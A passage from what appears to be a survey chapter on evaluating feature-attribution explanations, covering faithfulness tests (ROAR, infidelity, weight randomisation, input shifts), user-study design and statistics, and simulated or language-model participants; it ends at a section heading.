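*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a more damaging example. Suppose the correct label always equals x₁, and x₂ is pure noise. If a badly trained model relies on x₂, a faithful attribution ranks x₂ highest. ROAR then removes x₂ and trains a new network, which learns the label from x₁, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score. An attribution that always ranks x₁ highest, regardless of the model, gets a perfect score.

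In a 2026 version of the paper, they tested whether this weakness affects real comparisons. Blurring a finished heatmap cannot add information about the model, yet it improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons and improved scores on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81. Some of the gains were small, but a test on bird photographs shows why they occurred. Networks retrained on photographs with a random half of the pixels removed still reached 71% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 28% when the removed half was a single random rectangle. Neither pattern depends on a model, so the difference came from the shape of the removed area, and ROAR gives better scores to heatmaps that highlight solid blocks.

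### Infidelity and stability

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast. If wᵢ is the score per unit of feature i, and I is a random change subtracted from the input, then the attribution forecasts a drop in output of ΣIᵢwᵢ. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of that forecast:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i I_iw_i-\bigl(f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

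For the earlier product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the gradient is (3, 2). Integrated Gradients assigns 3 to each feature, or (1.5, 1) per unit of input.

| Change | Actual drop | Gradient's forecast | Squared error | Integrated Gradients' forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set x₁ to 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Set x₂ to 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Set both to 0 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 | 0 |

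The gradient is perfect if the test removes one feature at a time, and Integrated Gradients is perfect if it removes both together. Yeh and colleagues proved quite generally that the best method depends on how the test changes the input. Occlusion minimises infidelity when the test removes single features, gradients in the limit of tiny changes to single features, and the Shapley value when the test removes random sets of features drawn from a particular distribution. Any method that satisfies completeness is optimal when the test only replaces the whole input with its baseline.

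An infidelity score therefore means little unless readers know which input changes were used to compute it. In an ImageNet test that removed square patches, the attribution that the researchers had designed for square patches scored 0.04, where lower is better. Guided backpropagation, which satisfies none of the six axioms, scored 0.15, better than Integrated Gradients at 0.24.

They also measure *stability*, as the largest change in the attributions when the input moves by at most r:

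$$\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert a(y)-a(x)\rVert$$

They call this max-sensitivity, though it is unrelated to the sensitivity axiom. Lower values are better, so an explanation that never changes, such as the same heatmap for every picture, gets a perfect score. Some instability may also come from the model itself, and useful advice sometimes has to change abruptly, as the previous section showed. Stability is therefore informative only alongside a measure of faithfulness. Smoothing can improve both. On handwritten digits, adding SmoothGrad to plain gradients cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey describe both measures as standard.

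### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that takes less computation and needs no altered inputs. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the last layer to the first, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be showing it. The gradient of a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. A companion test compares heatmaps from a normal network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

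*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, hardly responded. Later accounts disagree about the other methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods that fully passed, while Sarpong and Commey list seven that passed the weight test. One of the seven is gradient times input, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the outline of the bird in the test picture stays visible in its maps throughout. This is expected, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture.

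Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers compare two heatmaps. When Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a network, the rank correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients maps was 0.18 with signed scores and 0.61 with absolute values, which many displays use. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports correlations near zero for the same method after randomising only the last layer. It also suggests that randomising weights makes a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a map can change simply because it has become noisier.

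*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the verdict also depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures that each combined two objects, and networks trained to label only one of them. Even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its map clearly differed from the one for a random network. This suggests that on photographs of a single object, a map may look unchanged when the network is randomized because the object's edges and the evidence for the label are in much the same place. The result weakens the general case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs.

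Passing the test proves little, because a method that drew fresh random noise for every model would pass easily. A clear failure is more informative, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues showed on brain scans in 2026. When they randomised only the final classifying layer, the network could no longer tell tumours apart, but the maps from LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals. The maps from Eigen-CAM were unchanged, because it uses only the activations of an earlier layer. When they randomised deeper layers as well, most of the methods differed by less than the variation from one random draw to the next, so the test could identify the worst methods but not rank the others.

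### Adding a constant to every input

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed a test of whether attributions change in response to factors that do not affect the model's decision. The tester adds a constant to every input and adjusts the model to cancel it. Predictions stay the same, so attributions should too.

Suppose the lender starts recording income as the amount above €40,000 and raises the constant in its formula from 0.30 to 0.70. Every applicant gets the same score as before. The refused applicant's income changes from 30 to −10 in the records, and the attributions for income change as follows:

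| Method | Original records | Shifted records |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline always the number 0 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline always no income | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| SHAP, average applicant | −0.10 | −0.10 |

This test checks a special case of the requirement that scores should not depend on units. Integrated Gradients passes as long as the baseline shifts with the data. The test catches a common software mistake. Image software often rescales pixels so that zero stands for the average colour, so a developer who leaves the baseline at zero is comparing the picture with the average colour instead of black.

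### Overlap with an annotated or planted region

Many papers compare heatmaps with boxes that people have drawn around objects. In the *pointing game*, a method scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. Other scores measure how much the highlighted area and the box overlap. A faithful heatmap loses points if the classifier uses the object's surroundings, such as the road beneath a car in an example from Petsiuk and colleagues.

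The brain-scan study may include faithful heatmaps that scored poorly on localisation. Gliomas and meningiomas, two kinds of tumour, took up similar shares of the scans, but the heatmaps of the study's own method were 4.2 times as concentrated on meningiomas as chance would predict and only 1.7 times on gliomas. Gliomas have blurred margins and swelling around them, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier used signs outside the annotated tumour. The opposite error also occurs, since LayerCAM had the best pointing-game score of the eight existing methods in the comparison even though its maps hardly changed when the classifier was randomised.

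Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by controlling which evidence a model learns to use. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. They scrambled the animal in many of the training pictures, so the network learned to rely on the caption. It was right 98% of the time when it saw only the caption and 50% when it saw only the animal, which is no better than guessing. A heatmap that highlights the animal is therefore demonstrably wrong. The test only checks whether a method finds the right half of a simple picture, so a method that passes may still fail on subtler evidence.

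### How design choices changed the verdict on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tried several versions of these tests on one medical model. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model was a *vision transformer*, a network that divides images into patches and uses *attention* weights to combine information from them. It classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

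They compared seven kinds of heatmap and four ways of removing a patch. Three painted the patch black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, *attention masking*, blocked the patch from the transformer's calculations, so the model received no artificial colour. The table gives deletion scores for some of the methods (lower is better). Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

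| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All the methods clearly beat random removal with attention masking, but with black patches they look only about as good as random removal, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. A hospital that tested only with black patches might have concluded that none of the heatmaps was useful.

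Poolpol and colleagues also stress that which method scores best depends on the test. Gradient Attention Rollout leads narrowly with black patches, while Grad-CAM leads narrowly with white ones. Gradient Attention Rollout also leads on the first 30% of patches removed, and Grad-CAM leads on insertion. But the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in all these comparisons, so the data do not show which is better.

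The choice of class had a larger effect. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, whereas plain attention maps are the same for every class. In the usual comparison, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and the last layer's attention map scores 0.407, where lower is better. Poolpol and colleagues then averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes so that the result, like the attention map, would not depend on the class. Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475, and the attention map did better by a margin well outside the confidence intervals. This may not be the fairest possible comparison, because the averaged version is their own construction and also treats negative gradients differently. Even so, part of Grad-CAM's advantage apparently came from being given the class to explain.

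The heatmaps alone would not have shown how the methods' scores compared. On a malignant scan, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, though their scores differed widely. On scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar scores but visibly different maps.

Other data may be less sensitive to what replaces the removed regions. Elisha and colleagues compared ten methods on four image models and three datasets, and reported that the trends stayed the same whether they replaced regions with black, blur or noise. The black and white patches in the breast study were far outside the range of any real scan, which may explain why they distorted the results so much.

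### A test inside a language model

With language models, researchers can change internal quantities directly and observe the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. Users of language models don't see these features, so the study concerns SHAP as a research tool, not as an explanation for users.

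Researchers trained two small classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using GPT-2's internal features, and computed SHAP scores for both. They then increased 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" moved. The size of a feature's SHAP score correlated with the size of its effect at 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the nonlinear one. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear classifier's weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

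On the nonlinear classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input agreed with one another much more closely than with the measured effects, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. A developer who treats agreement between methods as confirmation could therefore be misled.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

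The low correlations may come from the classifiers rather than from SHAP. The SHAP scores explained the small classifiers, but the study measured effects on GPT-2, and the classifiers may have used features that GPT-2 does not use to choose between the two words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose GPT-2 deliberately, since researchers want to learn about the language model, but this means that the study tests SHAP and the classifiers together.

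### Which tests can reject a method

A developer should start with the tests that can rule a method out, and run them on the model that users will see. If randomising the final layer leaves the heatmaps almost unchanged, the method cannot show what that layer learned. If a constant shift in the input changes the scores, the developer should adjust the baseline, or reject the method if it has no adjustable baseline. If a model demonstrably relies on a planted mark but the method gives the mark a low score, the method is unsuitable for finding that kind of fault. A method that passes all three tests is still a candidate, but it needs further evaluation.

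Deletion, insertion, infidelity and ROAR can rank the remaining methods, but only under stated assumptions. The baseline and the values that replace removed features should both follow from the user's question. ROAR is better suited to finding which features in a dataset carry information than to explaining a particular model. Stability should only decide between methods that are about equally faithful. Overlap with annotated objects shows whether a heatmap looks reasonable to people, not whether it is faithful to the model.

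Every ranking should include a random order and, for images, random blocks and a simple edge detector, none of which depends on the model. If a method does worse than these baselines, the test gives no reason to trust it. If every method does worse, as nearly happened with the black patches, the test is probably flawed. Repeating the ranking with a second reasonable replacement is also worthwhile. If the order changes or the confidence intervals overlap, the result is a tie, and the developer needs another basis for choosing, such as how well people perform with each explanation.

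## Designing a study with users

A study with people can distinguish between methods with the same computed scores, because it measures what someone can do with an explanation. It should measure the ability that the eventual users need.

### Choosing the ability

A lender who wants to test SHAP charts could ask participants four kinds of question.

| Ability | Example question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
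| Predict the model (forward simulation) | Will the model approve this applicant? | The model's output |
| Predict the effect of a change (counterfactual simulation) | Would €5,000 less debt raise the score? | Whether the output rises |
| Find a fault | Does the model use nationality? | Whether changing only nationality changes the output |
| Decide with advice | Will this applicant repay? | Whether the applicant repaid |

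The first two suit applicants, the third suits developers and auditors, and the last suits loan officers. An explanation can do well on one question and badly on another. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) simulated users working with functions that had small ripples. Explanations that captured every ripple were best for detecting whether a function used a feature. When a function also had a steady overall trend, explanations that captured only the trend were best for predicting the effect of a change.

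### When an easier task replaces the real one

Researchers often use forward simulation even when users will be making decisions with advice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this substitution with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of a plate of food and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

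In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw AI recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI help.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
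| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real decision: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

Accuracy on the prediction task did not indicate that the pictures would help people catch the AI's mistakes. In the real task, most people preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught fewer mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's output, but can skip it when making a decision. In a third study, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the pictures, as people had in the prediction task. Asking participants to think aloud may therefore change the behaviour a study is meant to measure.

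Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, but they used only one task, and neither explanation was a feature attribution. The rise in overall accuracy from 68% to 74% with explanations is also less certain than it looks, because they analyzed about 2,000 answers from 84 people as if the answers were independent. The comparison of 63% with 48% does not have this problem.

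Forward simulation can still serve as a minimum requirement. Baer and colleagues argue that an explanation that cannot help people predict a model's output in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. But if the users will be loan officers, the last study before release should have loan officers make loan decisions.

### Participants and prior knowledge

Anyone who can recognise a dog can predict most outputs of a good dog classifier without an explanation. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing tasks in which prior knowledge is useless. In a study by Nofshin and colleagues, participants diagnosed aliens using advice from an "alien researcher", and the instructions never mentioned AI. Baer and colleagues showed people curves in which a peak or a valley determined the class. Random fluctuations of similar size hid this feature, so people needed the heatmap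 to know where to look.

Participants given an invented task lack the domain knowledge that a doctor would use to reject a bad explanation. Such a study can test whether an explanation conveys information about the model, but testing whether the explanation adds to what doctors already know requires a study with doctors.

Pilot studies can reveal problems with the materials. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked people whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its predicted price. In pilots, participants struggled with three or more features, so the final study used two. In the first instructions, a positive score meant that the measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that increasing any measurement with a positive score would raise the price, the same misreading described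 earlier for SHAP. Chen and colleagues shortened the definition so that participants would work out their own strategy. A study of a finished product should keep the product's wording, because the product's users may misread it too.

A comprehension check can exclude many participants. Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed. The safest time to run the check is before assigning people to groups, as Baer and colleagues did. Otherwise, a confusing explanation may cause the weaker participants in its group to fail the check, which would make the group's results look better.

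### Comparison groups

One group should do the task without an explanation. A second should see a control explanation, since people may try harder, or look more closely at a picture, simply because it has a heatmap. The control in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) was a map of the areas that stand out visually in a picture, regardless of the classifier. Across the paper's three tasks, this control changed accuracy by between −6% and +2% relative to no explanation.

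If participants make decisions with a model's advice, one group should see the prediction or its confidence without an explanation. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which professional fraud analysts saw a transaction alone, the transaction with the model's fraud score, or both with the six most important features. In the food experiment, accuracy was 46% without AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Without the recommendations-only group, researchers would have credited explanations with the full 28-point gain, although 22 points came from the recommendations.

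### What can distort the results

An explanation *leaks* if it gives away the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients leak easily because of completeness. The refused applicant's scores add up to −0.40, so anyone who knows that the average applicant scores 0.62 can work out the output of 0.22 without learning how the model treats debt. Explanations are leaking if people can predict the output from the explanation alone, or if their accuracy collapses once the explanations are removed. Colin and colleagues show explanations during training and hide them during the test. Baer and colleagues keep their heatmaps visible, but the heatmaps mark only where the peak or valley is, not which of the two it is.

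Leakage is harder to avoid in written explanations. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. The paper therefore measures the benefit separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then gives the two results equal weight. For example, if explanations raise accuracy by 35 points on 80 leaking items and by 5 points on 20 non-leaking items, the average gain across all 100 items is 29 points, but the adjusted gain is 20.

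Participants also improve with practice, which can look like a benefit of the explanations. In a leaf-classification task, Colin and colleagues' participants without explanations improved from 70% to 79% over three sessions. If everyone works first without explanations and then with them, such a gain would be wrongly attributed to the explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) has this weakness, as Colin and colleagues point out. Varying the order, as Buçinca and colleagues did, spreads the effect of practice evenly across conditions, but people still remember what they learned about the model from the first explanation. Using a separate group for each condition avoids both problems but requires more participants.

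A third distortion arises when the model is nearly always right. If it is right on 95% of test items, a person who ignores the explanations and solves the task perfectly will predict its output 95% of the time. The signs are that participants who see no explanations score close to the maximum, and that participants are much less accurate on items the model gets wrong. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) recommend including extra model errors. If the model is wrong on half the items, the same person will predict its output only half the time. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs, because users will see errors less often in practice than in the study.

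Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect but can diverge from performance, as in the food experiment. Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked accuracy only when explanations were fully correct. They also asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used, and some who predicted the AI well named the wrong pattern. A study can include both measures but should report them separately from accuracy.

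### The Utility ratio

Colin and colleagues summarise the benefit of an explanation as a ratio. Let K be the number of training examples a person sees:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\text{accuracy at predicting the model after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training on the same examples without explanations}}$$

Suppose people reach 75% with heatmaps, 63% with a control explanation and 60% with no explanation. The heatmaps have a Utility of 75/60 = 1.25, and the control has 63/60 = 1.05. So 3 points of the heatmaps' 15-point gain may come from just having a picture.

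Some explanations help only after many examples, so Colin and colleagues measure the ratio after different numbers of examples (K) and take the area under the resulting curve. If the ratio is 1.10 after 5 examples, 1.20 after 10 and 1.30 after 15, the curve's average height is 1.20.

The Utility ratio depends heavily on how hard the task is. If people already reach 90% accuracy without explanations, it cannot exceed 1.11. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 80% to 96% both give 1.20, although the first group started at chance in a two-way choice and the second ended almost perfect. Researchers should therefore report both accuracies with the ratio.

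### How many people to recruit

Suppose the lender wants to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy between two groups. The number of people needed in each is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where d is the difference and σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between people. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With d = 0.10 and σ = 0.20,

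$$n=\frac{2\times7.84\times0.04}{0.01}\approx63.$$

Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 requires about 250 participants per group instead of 63. Comparing five explanations with the same control, and correcting for the five tests, raises the number for a 10-point difference from 63 to 94.

The hardest part is guessing σ, and a pilot study gives a better estimate. Baer and colleagues planned for a σ of 0.173 but found values up to 0.237, partly because some people learned to use the fully correct explanations while others stayed near chance. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 47 people per group at the planned value and 89 at the highest value they found.

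Asking each person more questions does little to reduce the number of participants a study needs. If average accuracy is 60% and each person answers 20 questions, doubling the test to 40 questions reduces the number of participants needed only from 63 to about 55, because most of the variation is between people.

### Showing that a difference is small

A developer who wants to show that a simple chart works as well as a detailed one can use a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin fixed in advance. Baer and colleagues set this margin at 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 questions. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, since the study may just have been too small.

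They combined the non-inferiority test with an ordinary one-sided test for a loss, which gives four possible outcomes. The invented results below show the simple chart's accuracy minus the detailed chart's, in points, with σ = 0.20. The ordinary test detects a loss if the whole interval is below zero, and the non-inferiority test succeeds if the whole interval is above −10.

| People per group | Difference | 90% interval | Verdict |
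|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | −2 | −7.9 to +3.9 | No meaningful difference |
| 63 | −5 | −10.9 to +0.9 | Inconclusive |
| 63 | −12 | −17.9 to −6.1 | Meaningful reduction |
| 200 | −5 | −8.3 to −1.7 | Small but detectable |

With 63 people per group, the interval is almost 12 points wide, so it cannot fit between −10 and zero, and the last verdict is impossible. The label "meaningful reduction" can also mislead. It requires only that a loss of 10 points remains possible, so an observed loss of 8 points would also get it.

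The test supports the claim that the simple chart is not meaningfully worse. To claim that the charts are equivalent, the developer would also have to rule out that the simple chart is better by more than 10 points. The margin should reflect how harmful mistakes are. A 10-point margin allows two extra errors in 20, which would be too many for most diagnoses.

### Simulated users as a screen

Testing six methods with 63 people each takes 378 people, not counting any comparison group. Chen and colleagues propose testing the explanations on a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, before recruiting people. They train the agent on what a participant would see, such as the input and explanation, together with the correct answers. If it cannot answer new questions, the explanation may not contain the information needed to answer them.

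They compared agents with groups of 20 people on the furniture task and on finding a fault in a model's training data, where some missing ages had been filled in with the average. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Task | Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of a change | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of a change | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
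| Filled-in ages | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Filled-in ages | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Filled-in ages | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents identified the best explanation for each task, but they did far better than people. Small gaps in the agents' results did not reliably predict how people would do. SHAP helped the agent slightly on the furniture task, while people did slightly worse with it, though not by a statistically significant amount. Chen and colleagues advise acting only on large gaps.

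Unlike a human participant, an agent does not get overloaded, misread instructions or trust a chart because it looks professional. It also lacks an expert's outside knowledge. An agent can learn to use an unfaithful explanation if the explanation's errors are consistent, so screening with an agent does not replace tests of faithfulness.

Martin and colleagues applied the method to the fraud study. None of three explanation methods helped the agents more than the fraud score alone, and none had helped the analysts. This agreement is weak support for the method, since two studies can both find no difference because their confidence intervals are wide. Martin and colleagues also checked whether the agents copied the score. All the agents given explanations beat the original model, which Martin and colleagues took as evidence against copying. But the agent without explanations beat it too, so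 the improvement may have come from the transaction data. On individual transactions, the agents predicted the analysts' decisions about as well as the fraud score did.

Nofshin and colleagues gave their simulated users human limits, such as rounding numbers and following only two steps of logic. The simulations predicted 17 differences between explanations, of which 7 held among all participants and 13 among the better-performing half. No significant difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction. With about 10 people per condition, the study could easily have missed real differences. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that their simulations describe people who find a good strategy, and many users may not find one.

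### Language models as participants

Researchers can give language models the same instructions they give people, so the models need no special training for each task. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to compare explanations on a large scale, as an approximation to be followed by human studies. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. The rank correlation between the models' results and the human results averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

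The average is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and half of all random orderings of three conditions have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one. Kenny and colleagues also left a text-classification task out of the main average, because the models did so well without advice that explanations could not help much.

A model can rank explanations in the same order as people even if its accuracy is far from theirs. Suppose people score 70% with one explanation and 60% with another, and a model scores 92% and 80%. The model overestimates both scores by similar amounts, so the order is the same. But if people score 62% and 60%, a 3-point difference between the overestimates can reverse the order. Two recent Claude models' results had correlations of −0.5 with people's on a task where people had used explanations to improve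 a classifier and their scores differed little between explanations.

Poché and colleagues found that, on several datasets, language models could predict more than 70% of a text classifier's outputs when given only the task and the class names. Half the test items were classifier errors, so always giving the true label would have scored 50%. To score above 70%, the language models must have matched at least 40% of the errors. Adding attributions or other explanations usually changed their predictions little.

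Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", an explanation that links Class 0 to the word "surgeon" reveals the hidden label and nothing else about the classifier. This deliberately useless explanation beat every real method of the same type. The models given these explanations had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

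Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to shortlist explanations but do not expect them to replace user testing. To shortlist this way, Poché and colleagues recommend using several language models, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and including a deliberately leaking explanation among the candidates. If the leaking explanation ranks first, the developer should discard the ranking.

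## Whether attributions help people predict a model

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) provides evidence that a feature attribution can help people predict a model. Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

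Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation, and ten returned to test a second. LIME listed five features with their weights. Anchors gave a simple rule. A *prototype* was a similar example from the training data, and a *decision-boundary* explanation changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped. The fifth combined the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the network's output and predicted its output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. The network was right on half the new cases in the forward test, so guessing the true label would have scored 50%. Half the edits in the counterfactual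 test changed the network's output, so always answering "no change" would also have scored 50%.

The table pools the two tests. It gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Film reviews (63% before) | Income records (71% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) | **+11.3 (2.4 to 20.1)** |
| Anchors | +1.7 (−7.7 to 11.1) | +5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6) |
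| Prototype | +3.7 (−6.0 to 13.4) | +1.7 (−8.4 to 11.8) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (−15.2 to 11.3) | +5.3 (−4.8 to 15.4) |
| All four combined | +3.8 (−7.3 to 14.9) | +0.3 (−10.0 to 10.6) |

Only the LIME group on income records showed a clear gain. Its p-value of .014 is above the .005 threshold that a strict correction for the table's ten comparisons would require. Practice could also explain some of the gain, but the other four groups had the same practice on the same records and gained only 3 points on average. The study does not establish that LIME works better on tabular data than on text, because the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points.

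One review shows how LIME can fail on text. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the prediction negative. LIME had listed all three words, but with weights below 0.04 against a starting value of 0.91, so readers had no reason from the list to expect that replacing them would change the prediction. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers about this review were correct after people saw explanations.

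The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. LIME had the highest average rating in both domains. The combined explanations were second, although they improved students' accuracy on income records by only 0.3 percentage points. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the chance of a correct answer between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tables. These intervals include zero, so Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, though they could not rule out a modest link.

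### Showing the coefficients of a house-price model

LIME only approximates a network, so when its explanations don't help people, the explanations may be unfaithful or people may be misreading them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ruled out unfaithful explanations by using linear models and showing people the actual coefficients. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

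The smaller model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicted 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. The larger model used six more features but made the same rounded predictions for the ordinary test apartments. Of the participants given a model, half saw its coefficients and half saw only its predictions. Every participant saw all eight features of each apartment.

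In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. The published test statistics imply that showing the coefficients reduced the average error by about 0.6 standard deviations for the two-feature model but increased it by about 0.2 for the eight-feature model. In the second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, the error fell by about 0.8 standard deviations for the two-feature model and rose by about 0.3 for the eight-feature model. So people can be slightly worse at predicting a model when they see a perfectly accurate list of its coefficients than when they see no list.

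Predicting the model better did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done best to copy the model's predictions, but those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients followed it no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. The last test apartment was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 was for bathrooms. Participants who saw coefficients corrected this inflated price less than those who did not, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

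Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes of the difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't. Participants had to guess the model's output before giving their own price, so those who could work out the inflated figure may have stayed close to it. Reading the coefficients may also have distracted them from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, where 800 people didn't have to guess the model's output, so staying close to that guess cannot be the whole explanation. The difference was no longer detectable when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which is consistent with distraction.

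A pilot for the third experiment suggests that people also adopt a simple model's rule as their own. Participants who had seen the two-feature model's coefficients priced new apartments closer to its predictions, even before they saw those predictions. Adopting a model's rule makes the model easier to simulate, but may make its mistakes look more reasonable.

### What people do with the bars

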